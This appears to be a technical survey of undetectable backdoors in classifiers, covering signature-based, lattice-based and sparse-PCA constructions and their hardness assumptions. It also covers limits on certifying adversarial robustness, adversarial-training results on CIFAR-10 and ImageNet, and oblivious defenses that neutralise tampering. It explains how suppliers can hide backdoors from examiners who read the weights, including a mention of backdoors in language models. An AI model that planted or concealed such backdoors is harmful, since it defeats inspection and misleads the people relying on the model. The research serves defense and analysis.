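Goldwasser and colleagues prove that a supplier can plant a black-box undetectable backdoor in any model. The proof uses *digital signatures*, which software companies attach to updates to prove where the updates came from. The holder of a secret key can sign a message, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. Without the secret key, forging a signature is infeasible, even for someone who has seen many signed messages. The altered classifier behaves exactly like the original unless its input carries a valid signature.

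The guarantee is stronger than the definition requires, because even someone with the altered model's full description cannot feasibly find an input on which it differs from the original. Customers who compare their cleaned applications can't work out how to clean another one, a property that Goldwasser and colleagues call *non-replicability*. However, someone who reads the weights may well notice that the network contains a signature checker. Goldwasser and colleagues describe a version that looks more like an ordinary network, but they could not prove that it would go undetected in an inspection.

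The input must also be large enough to hold the signature. With a 2,048-bit signature, the key holder may have to change up to 2,049 values, which is 1.4% of the values in an ImageNet photograph but two thirds of those in a CIFAR-10 picture. Each change can be tiny, as in the final digits of the loan amount.

### Two simple networks, if the examiner has every weight

The white-box results cover far fewer models. One is for *random Fourier features*, which uses a network with a single hidden layer. The algorithm draws the hidden layer's weights at random, keeps them fixed, and trains only the output weights. A dishonest supplier can run this algorithm correctly on the bank's own data and plant a backdoor by tampering only with the random numbers. Proof that the supplier ran the right program on the right data would not expose the backdoor unless it also covered where the random numbers came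 from.

Untampered hidden weights follow a normal distribution. The altered weights look the same in almost every direction, but along one secret direction they bunch into thin, evenly spaced layers, which researchers call "Gaussian pancakes". An examiner who doesn't know the direction would have to find it among all the directions of a high-dimensional space.

The evidence that this is hard comes from *lattices*, regular grids of points in many dimensions. Goldwasser and colleagues assume that efficient quantum algorithms cannot solve at least one of two problems:

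- estimating, to within a factor that grows like a power of the dimension, how long the lattice's shortest non-zero vector is (GapSVP);
- finding a full set of independent vectors that are nearly as short as possible (SIVP).

Earlier work had shown that anyone with an efficient way to tell pancakes from normally distributed points could use it on a quantum computer to solve both problems for every lattice. An examiner who could efficiently detect the tampering would therefore disprove the assumption.

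The other white-box result concerns a network with one hidden layer of random ReLU units. The altered weights vary slightly more than they should along a secret direction involving only a few coordinates. Detecting such a direction is called *sparse PCA*, and it is hard if the *planted clique* conjecture is true. If a coin toss decides whether each pair among a million people are friends or strangers, the largest group of mutual friends will almost certainly have fewer than 40 members. The conjecture implies that if someone then secretly makes all the members of a much larger group friends with one another, but keeps the group well below 1,000 (the square root of a million), no efficient method can reliably detect the change.

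Both white-box backdoors are easy to copy. The backdoor key is a fixed change added to the input, so anyone who sees an input before and after the change can recover the key by subtracting one from the other. Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether a backdoor can be both non-replicable and white-box undetectable.

Collins, Cumberland and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features*, built the random Fourier features backdoor in small networks with up to 128 inputs. Standard statistical tests found no significant difference between altered and honestly trained networks in their weights or outputs. Their accuracies were nearly the same in the main experiment, at 68.8% and 68.4%. But passing a few standard tests is weak evidence that no efficient examiner could detect the backdoor. Collins and colleagues also warn that the hardness theorems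 describe what happens as the problem grows, and do not show that networks of this size are secure.

The small size of the lattice problem that hides the key is a serious limitation of the theorem. The key changes only a few coordinates, to keep the overall change small, and the lattice problem has only that many dimensions. If the key changes about √n of a picture's n values, a CIFAR-10 picture with 3,072 values gives a problem with about 55 dimensions, while practical lattice encryption uses several hundred.

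### What follows for certifying robustness

Suppose somebody invents a training method whose classifiers have no adversarial examples, and a supplier can plant an undetectable backdoor in one of them. The altered classifier then has an adversarial example at every input, yet no efficient test can distinguish it from a perfectly robust one, because such a test would also detect the backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues therefore see undetectable backdoors as a major obstacle to certifying robustness. The argument doesn't depend on how the training method works, so it would also apply to future methods.

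How widely the argument applies depends on what the test has access to. If the test only runs the classifier, the signature result gives a backdoor for classifiers trained by any method. Suppose the supplier of the top classifier on RobustBench had planted a backdoor that reads a signature from the last bit of each colour value. No efficient attack would have found it, and the leaderboard would have shown about the same accuracy under attack. The true robust accuracy at the usual limit of 8/255 could have been zero, since changing the last bit of a colour value alters it by only 1/255.

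To cover a test that reads the weights, the argument requires a training method that produces perfectly robust classifiers and also allows a white-box undetectable backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues do not provide one. Their random Fourier features result holds even if the supplier trains the output weights with a method designed for robustness. However, such a method protects against small changes to the features, and a small change to the input can change the features greatly.

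A valid proof of robustness remains reliable despite the theorem. Some methods use the weights to prove that no change below a certain size can alter an answer, and such a proof holds no matter who built the model. These methods cannot certify the altered classifiers. If the backdoor is undetectable, an efficient method can certify almost none of the honest ones either, because otherwise it could be used to detect the backdoor.

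### What the key is worth

A backdoor is useful only if its key lets the holder do something other people can't. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, point out that the 2022 paper did not check this. They report that, for random Fourier features, an outsider can efficiently find stronger adversarial examples than the key provides. They credit Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn with the observation.

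A short calculation suggests why. Each feature is the cosine of a random combination of the inputs. If an input moves a distance t in any direction, the correlation between a feature's old and new values is exp(−2π²t²). At t = 0.5 this is 0.007, so the features are nearly uncorrelated with their old values, and the new label is close to a coin toss. The key moves the input by at least 2 on the same scale.

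Collins and colleagues' experiments show the same thing. In their main experiment, the real key changed 86.9% of the network's answers, and after they adjusted one setting it changed more than 99%. A random fake key changed 48.9%, so an outsider who could query the network would usually need only a few random attempts to change an answer. The real key is still more convenient, because the same change works on almost every input and requires no queries.

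The random ReLU network has a similar weakness. Goldwasser and colleagues analyse a version that compares the average of its features with a threshold, and this average grows in proportion to the length of the input vector. Anyone can therefore turn a negative answer into a positive one by scaling up the input, and the key reduces the necessary change by at most a constant factor.

The signature backdoor can be much more useful to an attacker because, if the original classifier is robust, only the key holder can produce adversarial examples for the altered one.

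### Deep networks and examiners with unlimited time

Bogdanov and colleagues prove a different result for deep networks, in which the key has a measurable value and even unlimited computing power hardly helps an examiner who has only the weights. The networks must meet three conditions:

- the first layer multiplies the n input values by a table of normally distributed random numbers to give m values, with m much smaller than n, and training leaves this table unchanged;
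- the remaining layers stretch or shrink distances only by limited factors;
- the inputs are whole numbers in a limited range, as pixel values are.

As in the 2022 white-box results, the supplier tampers only with random numbers, in this case those in the first layer. The proof bounds the *total variation distance* between honest and altered models. This is the largest possible difference between the chance that a test raises the alarm on an altered model and the chance that it does so on an honest one, however long the test takes. Apart from constant and logarithmic factors, the distance is at most

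√(m/n).

The key in this construction is a change to the input that the first layer almost cancels out. An examiner with unlimited time could find such a change by trying every possibility, but finding one would not show that the model had been altered, because unaltered random tables almost always have such changes too. An altered model differs only in that its supplier already knows one.

Bogdanov and colleagues show that the tampering leaves a small trace, because the squares of the weights in an altered first layer add up to slightly less than they should. For example, if the layer reduces 3,072 values to 100, the total averages 307,200 in an unaltered model and about 307,100 in an altered one, but it typically varies by about 780 between models. A test of this total could catch 52.5% of altered models, but it would also flag 47.5% of unaltered ones. According to the theorem, no test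 of a single model can do much better, although an examiner who had several hundred altered models from one supplier could combine the evidence.

Bogdanov and colleagues measure the value of the key by its *strength*. They take the smallest distance between the outputs for two different inputs that an efficient outsider can achieve, and divide it by the distance that the key holder can achieve. A strength above 1 means that the key gives a real advantage. Their theorem guarantees a strength of roughly

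2^(n/m) / (β√(nm)),

where β measures how unevenly the later layers stretch distances. With 3,072 inputs, m = 100 and β = 1, this is about three million, if we ignore constant and logarithmic factors.

This advantage is the ability to alter an image substantially while leaving the network's representation of it almost unchanged, which is the reverse of changing a label by a small perturbation. That ability could cause trouble in a system that matches images by comparing their representations. But the alteration is a fixed pattern that the supplier draws at random, so the key does not let its holder make one chosen person's face match another's.

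The conditions also exclude most image classifiers, because ordinary networks train their first layer. A classifier with ten classes also breaks the rule about distances, because it has to compress its features into ten scores. The theorem therefore applies to *embedding models*, which turn each input into a vector for other programs to use. If someone builds a classifier on top of such a model, it will usually give the same label to two inputs with nearly the same vector.

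Bogdanov and colleagues demonstrated the effect with an embedding model for Fashion-MNIST. The model's vector for an altered picture of an ankle boot was much closer to the original's vector than the vector for another ankle boot was. They had to enlarge the pattern and reduce the contrast of the images to make the change visible. A simple classifier that used the model's vectors was about 89% accurate, or 86.5% on the low-contrast images. The first layer reduced 784 pixels to 256 values. For those dimensions, the strength formula gives about 0.02 even with β = 1, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that the key had any advantage.

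They also tested three ways of searching for a competing change, using a single layer with 100 inputs and 10 to 30 outputs. The key's change came hundreds of millions of times closer to cancelling out than the best change any of them found. However, the backdoor in these tests was stronger than the theorem allows for a statistically hidden one, and an examiner with unlimited time could detect it. Bogdanov and colleagues think it plausible that efficient examiners would still miss it, but have not proved this.

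A developer could also put the key to honest use by publishing it to prove that they had trained the model, since nobody else could feasibly produce a pair of inputs that the model represents so similarly.

### Obfuscated networks and pre-trained classifiers

*Indistinguishability obfuscation* scrambles programs so that, if two programs of the same size always give the same outputs, nobody can feasibly tell which one a scrambled version came from. Bogdanov and colleagues report that in 2024 Alkis Kalavasis and others used this technique to plant white-box undetectable backdoors in a class of neural networks and language models. These results cover larger models than the 2022 ones, but the method is far too slow for practical use. Even the models without a backdoor must contain scrambled circuits, so the theorem does not show that a backdoor could hide in an ordinary network.

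In 2021, Moitra, Mossel and Sandon used obfuscation for a different deception. As Goldwasser and colleagues describe it, a dishonest trainer can produce a model that is right on all its training data and wrong on everything else, yet is indistinguishable from one that has learned the task. Unlike a backdoored model, this one would fail an ordinary test on data the trainer has never seen.

*Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues, 2026) extended the sparse-PCA approach to pre-trained image classifiers. Its proof compares the altered model with a slightly randomised copy of the original.

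### The assumptions in 2026

The results depend on different assumptions, and a failed assumption would not always expose the tampering.

| Backdoor | Assumption | What could happen if the assumption is false |
|---|---|---|
| Signatures, any model | Some functions are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse | Queries might reveal the backdoor |
| Random Fourier features | Lattice problems are hard for quantum computers | The weights might reveal the backdoor |
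| Random ReLU network | Planted cliques are hard to detect | The weights might reveal the backdoor |
| Deep network with a fixed random first layer | Lattice problems are hard | Outsiders might match the key holder, but the tampering would stay hidden |
| Obfuscated networks | Secure obfuscation is possible | The weights might reveal the backdoor |

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic released four papers on lattice cryptography, with results found by an internal version of its Claude model. Martin (2026), in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say*, reports that one describes a new quantum attack and the other three support the security of lattice-based encryption. The attack works on module lattices, whose extra algebraic structure makes encryption more efficient. The attack's running time grows much more slowly with problem size than that of earlier attacks.

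The backdoor theorems rely on general lattices, which need not have this structure. A group of cryptographers notes in CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) that Anthropic reported no better attack on unstructured lattices, and that its other results strengthen the theoretical basis for using them. The new attack therefore does not weaken the assumption behind the random Fourier features backdoor or the deep network backdoor.

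A future discovery could still undermine the assumption that these lattice problems are hard for quantum computers. *Beyond LWE* (2026) considers a hypothetical in which quantum computers can efficiently solve the dihedral coset problem, a question about hidden symmetries. They could then also efficiently solve GapSVP and SIVP, at least for some of the approximation factors that the backdoor theorems allow. *The Quantum Learning Menagerie* (2026), a survey of quantum learning, lists the existence of an efficient quantum algorithm for *learning with errors*, a closely related lattice problem, as an open question but considers such an algorithm highly unlikely.

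The signature result is harder to undermine because it does not depend on any particular signature scheme. The security newsletter *AI found critical cryptography flaws but the labs won’t say where* (BagheeraAltered, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have confirmed finding weaknesses in cryptographic algorithms they have not named. Even if one of these is a widely used signature scheme, a supplier could switch to another, and the theorem would still hold as long as one secure scheme exists.

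## The argument that robust classifiers are possible, and how hard they are to find

In *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*, Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023) argue mathematically that robust classifiers can exist, whereas the arguments so far have all favoured the attacker. People recognise objects in photographs despite tiny changes, and some defences come with proofs of robustness on standard image collections, so theorems that rule out robust classifiers can't apply to every kind of data. They look for the property of the data that determines whether a robust classifier exists.

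### What a robust classifier requires of the data

They measure a classifier f by its *robust risk* at distance e, which is the probability that a random input x with true label y has a point near it that f gets wrong:

R(f, e) = Pr(f(x′) ≠ y for some x′ within distance e of x).

This is one minus the robust accuracy, measured over the whole data distribution instead of a test set. All inputs lie in a ball of radius 1, and the data points are far enough from its surface that no perturbation of length e can move them outside the ball.

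A class is *localised* if most of it fits into a very small volume. More exactly, its distribution q is localised with constants C, e and δ if there is a set S with

q(S) ≥ 1 − δ and volume of S ≤ C·exp(−ne),

where n is the number of dimensions. (Pal and colleagues call such distributions "concentrated", but concentration of measure is a different property, which evenly spread data often have.)

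The first theorem is that if a classifier has a robust risk of at most δ at distance e, at least one class is localised with the same e and δ. The constant C is the volume of the region that the classifier assigns to that class. If there are K equally common classes, all of them are localised, with Kδ in place of δ and the volume of the largest region as C.

To prove this, take a class whose own robust risk is at most δ, which must exist because the overall risk is an average over the classes. Let A be the region with that class's label, and let its core be the points at least e from the edge of A. Only inputs in the core are safe, so the core holds at least 1 − δ of the class. The balls of radius e around the core's points all lie inside A. The Brunn–Minkowski inequality, a classical result about the volumes of such combined sets, then limits the core's volume to (1 − e)ⁿ times the volume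 of A, which is less than exp(−ne) times the volume of A.

Tyukin and colleagues used nearly the same geometry to show that data spread through a ball must lie near its surface. Pal and colleagues reversed the argument to show that data that avoid the edge of a region can occupy only a tiny part of it.

Being localised is therefore a weak condition. A class that evenly fills a ball of radius 0.99 meets it, and the assumption that the data keep a distance e from the surface of the unit ball already makes every class localised, with C equal to the volume of the whole ball. We learn more from the theorem only if the classifier gives the class a much smaller region. Pal and colleagues acknowledge a related limitation. If 95% of the pictures show dogs and 5% show cats, a classifier that always answers "dog" has a robust risk of only 5% at any distance, but we learn very little about the data from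 its success.

Localised classes don't guarantee a robust classifier, because two classes might occupy the same small set. Pal and colleagues therefore define a stronger condition, which requires a set Sₖ for each class k such that:

- Sₖ holds at least 1 − δ of the class;
- at most γ of the class lies within 2e of the other classes' sets.

Under this condition, they prove that some classifier has a robust risk of at most δ + γ at distance e. This classifier labels a point k if the point is within e of Sₖ and not within e of any other class's set. An input that belongs to Sₖ and is more than 2e from all the other sets keeps its label after any perturbation of length up to e, because it is still within e of Sₖ and more than e from the others. At most a fraction δ + γ of the class fails to meet these requirements. The proof depends only on the distance between classes, not on volume.

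### Two thin classes

A small example shows why the existence theorems do not guarantee adversarial examples for such data. Let each picture have 3,072 values between 0 and 1. In both classes, the first 100 values can be anything in that range. The other 2,972 lie within 0.005 of 0.45 in class A and within 0.005 of 0.55 in class B. The pictures in each class are spread evenly over the values allowed for that class.

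Two random members of the same class are typically 4.1 apart, so there is variety within each class. The closest members of different classes are 4.9 apart. A classifier can average the last 2,972 values and compare the result with 0.5. It makes no mistakes, and neither a perturbation shorter than 2.45 nor one of up to 8/255 per value can change its answer.

The cube theorem of Shafahi and colleagues still holds here but gives no useful guarantee. Each class fills only a fraction 10⁻⁵⁹⁴⁴ of the cube, so the density limit U is 10⁵⁹⁴⁴. The formula then guarantees nothing until the perturbation reaches a length of about 66, which is longer than the cube's diagonal of 55.

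Pal and colleagues make the same point with data on a high-dimensional sphere of radius 1. One class surrounds a pole, with its members' distances from the pole spread evenly between 0 and 0.1. Nearly all the area of such a cap is near its rim, so this even spread makes the density grow without limit towards the pole. The other class covers the rest of the sphere evenly. If the classifier's boundary follows the rim, a perturbation of 0.01 can change the label of 10% of the first class and almost none of the second, because most of the second class lies near the equator, about 1.5 from the boundary. The density bound gives no information for perturbations of any size, because the highest density is infinite.

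Thinness alone doesn't make data easy to classify robustly. The theorem of Fawzi and colleagues about image generators also covers data on surfaces with no volume, and it still implies that adversarial examples exist. A smooth generator can't produce two large classes with a wide gap between them, because it would also have to produce the pictures in between. The two thin classes above are easy to classify robustly because nothing lies in the gap between them.

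Neither of Pal and colleagues' theorems gives a general method for finding the robust classifier, because nobody knows the sets Sₖ for photographs. Pal and colleagues do construct a robust classifier for data near a few flat, low-dimensional surfaces. It rebuilds each image as a combination of a few training images and takes a vote among their labels. They prove that its answer can't change as long as the same training images stay in the combination, and this guarantee covers even large perturbations in some directions. On 100 handwritten digits from MNIST, the classifier was right about 97% of the time. It took 11.7 seconds per image, and an attack free to perturb the image in any direction could still change its answers.

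### People as an existence proof

If people can classify photographs robustly, then a robust classifier for photographs exists, however hard it is to build. Pal and colleagues rely on this when they suggest that natural images are probably localised. They also use it to argue against the theorems that derive adversarial examples from ordinary mistakes. People sometimes mistake a badly written 5 for a 6, but such mistakes don't seem to be only a tiny change away from every other digit.

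Pal and colleagues assert, without measuring it, that people are robust. Measuring it is hard because robust accuracy depends on the worst perturbation, and nobody can compute a gradient through a person's judgement to search for it. Experimenters can show people images made to fool machines, but a person who resists those might still fail on images made to fool people.

Evidence suggests that people are very but not perfectly robust. Pal and colleagues cite a 2018 experiment by Elsayed and others, in which adversarial examples fooled both computer vision systems and people who had limited time to look. Bartoldson and colleagues (2024), who trained the CIFAR-10 model at the top of RobustBench, showed people some of the attacked pictures that had fooled it. They estimated that human accuracy under attack would also level off near 90%, because some changes within the limit of 8/255 leave a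 picture that no longer fits its original label. The study was small, but it suggests that 100% accuracy under attack is the wrong target for these tiny pictures.

### What adversarial training has achieved

Adversarial training tries to find a robust classifier directly. Ordinary training adjusts the weights w to reduce the average loss, a measure of how far the network's output is from the correct label. Adversarial training instead reduces the average of the worst loss within the permitted perturbation:

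minimise over w the average of max loss(f(x + δ; w), y), where the maximum is over all δ of size at most e.

The training program approximates that maximum by taking several gradient steps that increase the loss, moving the image back within the limit whenever a step takes it outside. It then updates the weights on the resulting image. Each update therefore takes several times as much computation as in ordinary training, and *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024) identifies this extra computation as the main obstacle to using larger networks and more data.

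Progress has nevertheless been substantial. The table shows the highest robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 for each year's models on RobustBench, at the usual perturbation limit of 8/255. No model from 2022 beat the best one from 2021.

| Year of the model | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| 2019 | 89.69% | 59.53% |
| 2020 | 91.10% | 65.87% |
| 2021 | 92.23% | 66.56% |
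| 2023 | 93.27% | 71.07% |
| 2024 | 93.68% | 73.71% |

*Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* still ranked the 2024 model first in June 2026, and Bunzel noted a month later that the leaderboard contained nothing newer than 2024. It also leaves out some stronger results. Wu, Song and colleagues reported 74.97% robust and 95.76% clean accuracy in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (2025). Among the CIFAR-10 results discussed here, only the classifier that makes random choices has higher robust accuracy, at 76.63%.

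Much of the improvement came from extra training images, most of them synthetic. The 2024 model used 300 million synthetic images, while CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images. Wu and colleagues measured the effect on one of their smaller networks. Trained only on real images, it reached 77.16% clean accuracy and 56.85% accuracy under a 40-step gradient attack. When 90% of the training images were synthetic, it reached 94.40% and 73.77%. A shortage of data had apparently been limiting both kinds of accuracy.

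Robustness is harder to achieve with more classes. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes and images the same size as CIFAR-10's, Wu and colleagues reached 44.07% robust and 82.45% clean accuracy. On ImageNet, the top RobustBench entry in Bunzel's survey had 62.12% robust and 78.80% clean accuracy, with a perturbation limit of 4/255, half the CIFAR-10 limit. The best ordinary ImageNet classifier in that survey was 91.0% accurate on clean images.

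The ImageNet figure may be too high. The model uses MeanSparse, a method for modifying networks after training, and Bunzel reports only its score under the standard attacks. Two CIFAR-10 models that use MeanSparse lost 2.2 and 3.1 points when researchers adapted the attack to them. On the other hand, the leaderboard doesn't include every published model, so 62.12% may not be the record.

All these figures are upper bounds on robust accuracy, but one older CIFAR-10 network on the leaderboard also has a proven lower bound: it withstands every change of up to 8/255 on at least 32.24% of the test pictures. The standard attacks left it with 32.64%, so its true robust accuracy lies between those two figures. This shows that provable robustness is possible on real photographs, but the network's clean accuracy is only 44.73%.

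### Stable and unstable networks with the same test results

A robust classifier may exist and still be hard to find. Pal and colleagues note that their results are compatible with earlier work on the computational difficulty of finding one. Three other results identify further obstacles: test errors that don't reveal a lack of robustness, networks that are too small, and a conflict between robustness and accuracy. The researchers proved all three for specially constructed data, so these obstacles can arise but may not arise with photographs.

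*The Boundaries of Verifiable Accuracy, Robustness, and Generalisation in Deep Learning* (Bastounis, Gorban and colleagues, 2023) starts with a cube whose corners touch a sphere of radius 1. In n dimensions the cube has 2ⁿ corners, and every coordinate of a corner is either 1/√n or −1/√n. Half of the data are random corners of this cube, with label 1. The other half have label 0 and lie on the same sphere, outside a somewhat larger cube whose faces are (1 + t)/√n from the centre.

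One network gives label 1 to everything in the small cube and label 0 to everything else. It makes no mistakes on the training or test data. But every point with label 1 is at a corner of the decision boundary, so a tiny random perturbation keeps it inside the cube only if all n coordinates move inwards, which has a 1 in 2ⁿ chance of happening.

Another network has the same layers but places the faces of its cube at (1 + t/2)/√n, halfway between the classes. It also makes no mistakes, and no perturbation shorter than t/(2√n) can change its answer on any of the data. In 3,072 dimensions with t = 1, the faces are 0.018 from the centre in the unstable network and 0.027 in the stable one, and the stable network withstands every perturbation shorter than 0.009. Among 10,000 training and test examples, there are almost certainly at least 4,500 for which nearly any small perturbation would change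 the unstable network's answer.

An owner can't tell these networks apart by their errors, because neither makes any. Penalising large weights, a common way to make networks smoother, doesn't help either. The last step of each network checks only whether a number is negative, so shrinking all the weights and thresholds by the same factor doesn't change any answer.

The same trick makes the two networks' parameters arbitrarily close. Their weights are identical, and their thresholds differ by a small amount that shrinks with the other parameters. This closeness is less remarkable than it sounds, because any two ReLU networks with the same layout and this kind of last step would approach each other if all their parameters shrank towards zero.

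The theorem also leaves open whether training would ever produce the unstable network. It measures error by labels alone, whereas ordinary training usually uses scores. A point exactly on the boundary has a poor score, so training would tend to push the boundary away from it. Adding a little random noise to each example would also distinguish the two networks, because it would change nearly half of the unstable network's answers and none of the stable network's. In the two-ball model, by contrast, noise revealed almost nothing.

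Bastounis and colleagues also show that testing every available example for stability may not be enough. They move a few of the cube's corners outwards, so that they lie exactly at the corners of the stable network's boundary. If one input in a million lies at a moved corner, an owner with 10,000 examples has a 99% chance of seeing none and finding the network stable on every example. An ordinary user would be just as unlikely to meet such an input by accident, but an attacker could look for one.

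### Networks that are too small

In the cube example, the stable and unstable networks are the same size. Bastounis, Hansen and Vlačić showed in 2021 that a network can also be too small to be both accurate and stable. According to the survey by Bastounis and colleagues, for any fixed number of layers and layer sizes there are data with well-separated classes on which every accurate network is vulnerable to small perturbations. A larger network can be both accurate and stable on the same data.

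Three points in a plane illustrate the idea. One point, at (0, 0), belongs to class B, and the other two, at (−10, 0.1) and (10, 0.1), belong to class A. The classes are 10 apart. But a straight boundary that separates them has to pass between the B point and the line joining the two A points. That gap is only 0.1 wide, so at least one point is always within 0.05 of the boundary. A network with two hidden units can instead draw two vertical boundaries, at x = −5 and x = 5, which leaves every point 5 away from the nearest boundary.

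Larger networks tend to be more robust in practice. Bartoldson and colleagues trained two CIFAR-10 networks with 300 million synthetic images each. The larger one had a robust accuracy of 73.71% and the smaller one 71.59%. This is consistent with the theorem but doesn't confirm it, because nobody has shown that the smaller network couldn't represent a more robust classifier.

### When accuracy and robustness conflict

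*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras et al., 2019) describes data on which no classifier of any size can be both highly accurate and robust. The data has two classes, +1 and −1, and one strong feature that matches the class 95% of the time. It also has many weak features, say 3,072, each normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of 0.05 in class +1 and −0.05 in class −1.

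Each weak feature is almost useless alone, but their average identifies the class 99.7% of the time. An attacker who can change every value by 0.1 can shift the mean of the weak features from 0.05 to −0.05. They then look exactly like those of the other class, and a classifier that relies on their average is right only 0.3% of the time. A classifier that uses only the strong feature, which takes the value 1 or −1, keeps its 95% accuracy under this attack.

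No way of combining the features avoids the conflict. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy gets only 1% of ordinary inputs wrong. The strong feature is misleading for 5% of ordinary inputs, so the classifier can get at most a fifth of these wrong. When the strong and weak features disagree, it must therefore usually follow the weak ones. The attack makes the weak features misleading, so they now disagree with the strong feature on the other 95% of inputs. These attacked inputs look just like ordinary ones with a misleading strong feature, so the classifier gets at most a fifth of them right. Its robust accuracy is at most 19%.

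The argument requires features that help with accuracy but that a small attack can reverse. Experiments are needed to show whether photographs contain many such features. Trained networks usually lose accuracy when they are made robust. Bunzel compared hardened models with ordinary networks of the same or a similar design and found that the hardened models were less accurate by an average of 8.5 points on ImageNet and 17.5 on CIFAR-100. Only two of 184 models were more accurate than their ordinary counterparts, each by 0.4 points or less. The averages are rough because about half of the comparisons used a similar design when no figure was available for the exact one.

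Too little data or imperfect training could also cause a gap between trained models, and the results of Wu and colleagues suggest that this is part of the explanation. Their best model classifies 95.76% of clean pictures correctly, compared with 94.78% for the ordinarily trained network on RobustBench, although the best ordinary classifiers reach 99.5%. Using a larger network and training it for five times as long raised both clean and robust accuracy.

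Giving up accuracy doesn't always improve robustness. Wu and colleagues used a training method that penalises a network when its output changes under attack. Raising the penalty's weight from 2 to 6 reduced clean accuracy from 95.21% to 93.07% and robust accuracy from 71.22% to 70.69%.

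## The argument that tampering can be countered without being detected

An owner who can't find a backdoor may still be able to get rid of it. In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) compare this to washing your hands, which removes germs you can't see and does no harm if there are none. Their method runs the suspect model only on random inputs, where an accurate model is nearly always right, and uses the results to work out the answer for the owner's actual input. Shafi Goldwasser and Vinod Vaikuntanathan worked on both this paper and the 2022 paper about undetectable backdoors.

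### Asking about other inputs

The idea comes from research in the 1980s on correcting faulty programs. Suppose a program adds and subtracts whole numbers that wrap around after some large n, like the hours on a clock, but is wrong on a random 15% of inputs. To find x + y, pick a random number u, have the program compute x + u and y − u, and then have it add the two results. The u cancels out. All three steps are correct about 61% of the time, even if the program is always wrong about x + y. After 101 attempts with a new u each time, the chance that most are wrong is about 1%. Computer scientists call a problem *random self-reducible* if the answers to random cases yield the answer to any particular case in this way.

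Linear functions have a similar property. Suppose the true answer is a linear function of the input, and the inputs are spread evenly through a ball. The owner wants the value at a point x\*, where a backdoor may have changed the model's output f. They draw a random point x from the ball, and then another point x′ on the line that runs from x\* through x. If these points are at distances r and r′ from x\*, a straight line through the two outputs gives

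estimate at x\* = (r′·f(x) − r·f(x′)) / (r′ − r).

For example, suppose the model outputs 4.0 at distance 0.5 from x\* and 4.6 at distance 0.8. The output rises by 2 per unit of distance, so the value at x\* should be 3.0. The backdoor might make the model output 100 at x\*, but that doesn't affect the estimate, because the owner never runs the model there.

The owner has to choose x′ carefully. If x\* is at the centre of the ball and x′ is equally likely to be anywhere along the line, half the choices fall within half the radius. That inner region holds only 1/2ⁿ of the ball's volume, so a supplier could corrupt every output there without visibly reducing accuracy. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues instead make the probability of each distance r proportional to r^(n−1). Each point on its own is then a random point of the whole ball, so if the model is wrong on 1% of inputs, the chance that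 either output is wrong is at most 2%. The owner repeats the procedure, discards pairs that are too close together and takes the median estimate, so a few very inaccurate outputs can't shift the result.

This takes no labelled examples, and the number of runs doesn't depend on the dimension. Fitting a linear function from scratch takes at least about n labelled examples.

The method amplifies small errors in the model's outputs. If both outputs in the example were off by 0.01, the estimate could be off by 0.043. In high dimension the two points are usually at nearly the same distance from x\*, so errors grow roughly in proportion to the dimension n. To guarantee an estimate within 1 of the true value in 3,072 dimensions, the theorem requires the model to be within 1/61,440 of the true value on at least 99% of inputs. The supplier can still control where the estimate falls within the permitted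 error. An owner with some honestly labelled examples can use a refined version that removes any systematic bias and reduces the growth to about n^0.9.

The method extends to polynomials of degree d, with d + 1 points on each line, but the errors then grow much faster. For degree 2 in 3,072 dimensions, the constants in the proof require the model's usual error to be about four trillion times smaller than the error the owner will accept. Some growth is unavoidable, because small errors at random points can hide the difference between a polynomial and zero. For example, in the same number of dimensions, 1 − |x|² equals 1 at the centre of the unit ball but is below 0.005 at more than 99.9% of the ball's points.

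### Rebuilding the whole model

These methods are *local*, meaning they clean up one answer at a time, while a *global* method produces a complete new model. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues call either kind secure if its result is practically the same whichever accurate model the supplier delivered. They define a backdoor very broadly, as a malicious choice among all the models that are accurate enough, so a backdoor has no effect if that choice doesn't change the result.

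Their global method applies to inputs made of n values, each +1 or −1 and all combinations equally likely. Any function of such inputs is a weighted sum of products of coordinates. For example, the majority vote of three coordinates is

½(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − x₁x₂x₃).

The method assumes that every non-zero weight in the true function has a size of at least τ, which is ½ here. The owner runs the Goldreich–Levin algorithm on the supplier's model, which finds the model's large weights by querying it. If the model is accurate enough, each of its weights is within τ/3 of the true one. The products that belong in the sum then have weights of size at least 2τ/3, and the others have weights of size at most τ/3. The owner therefore gets the same list of products whatever else the supplier did. The owner then throws away the supplier's weights and estimates new ones from their own labelled examples.

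A decision tree of depth about log₂ n meets the condition, and the method rebuilds it in time that grows as a fixed power of n. Researchers conjecture that no algorithm can learn all such functions that quickly from random examples alone.

However, the supplier's model must be very accurate. If the labels follow a majority vote of three coordinates, the model may be wrong on at most 0.17% of inputs. For a decision tree that asks ten questions about 1,024 values, the limit is about one input in 38 million.

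### What the true labels must be like

The owner can check the model's accuracy with a random sample of labelled examples. The condition on the true labels is usually an assumption, but a dishonest supplier can't influence whether it holds, because the supplier doesn't choose those labels.

No method of this kind can work for all data. If the labels follow no pattern, the owner can learn nothing about one input from the answer at another. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues also cite a 2009 result by Feldman, which implies that if the inputs may have any distribution, querying a model gives no substantial advantage over having random labelled examples, so the owner might as well train a new model. They report that Christiano, Hilton, Lecomte and Xu used obfuscation to reach a similar negative conclusion for defenders who can read the model's weights.

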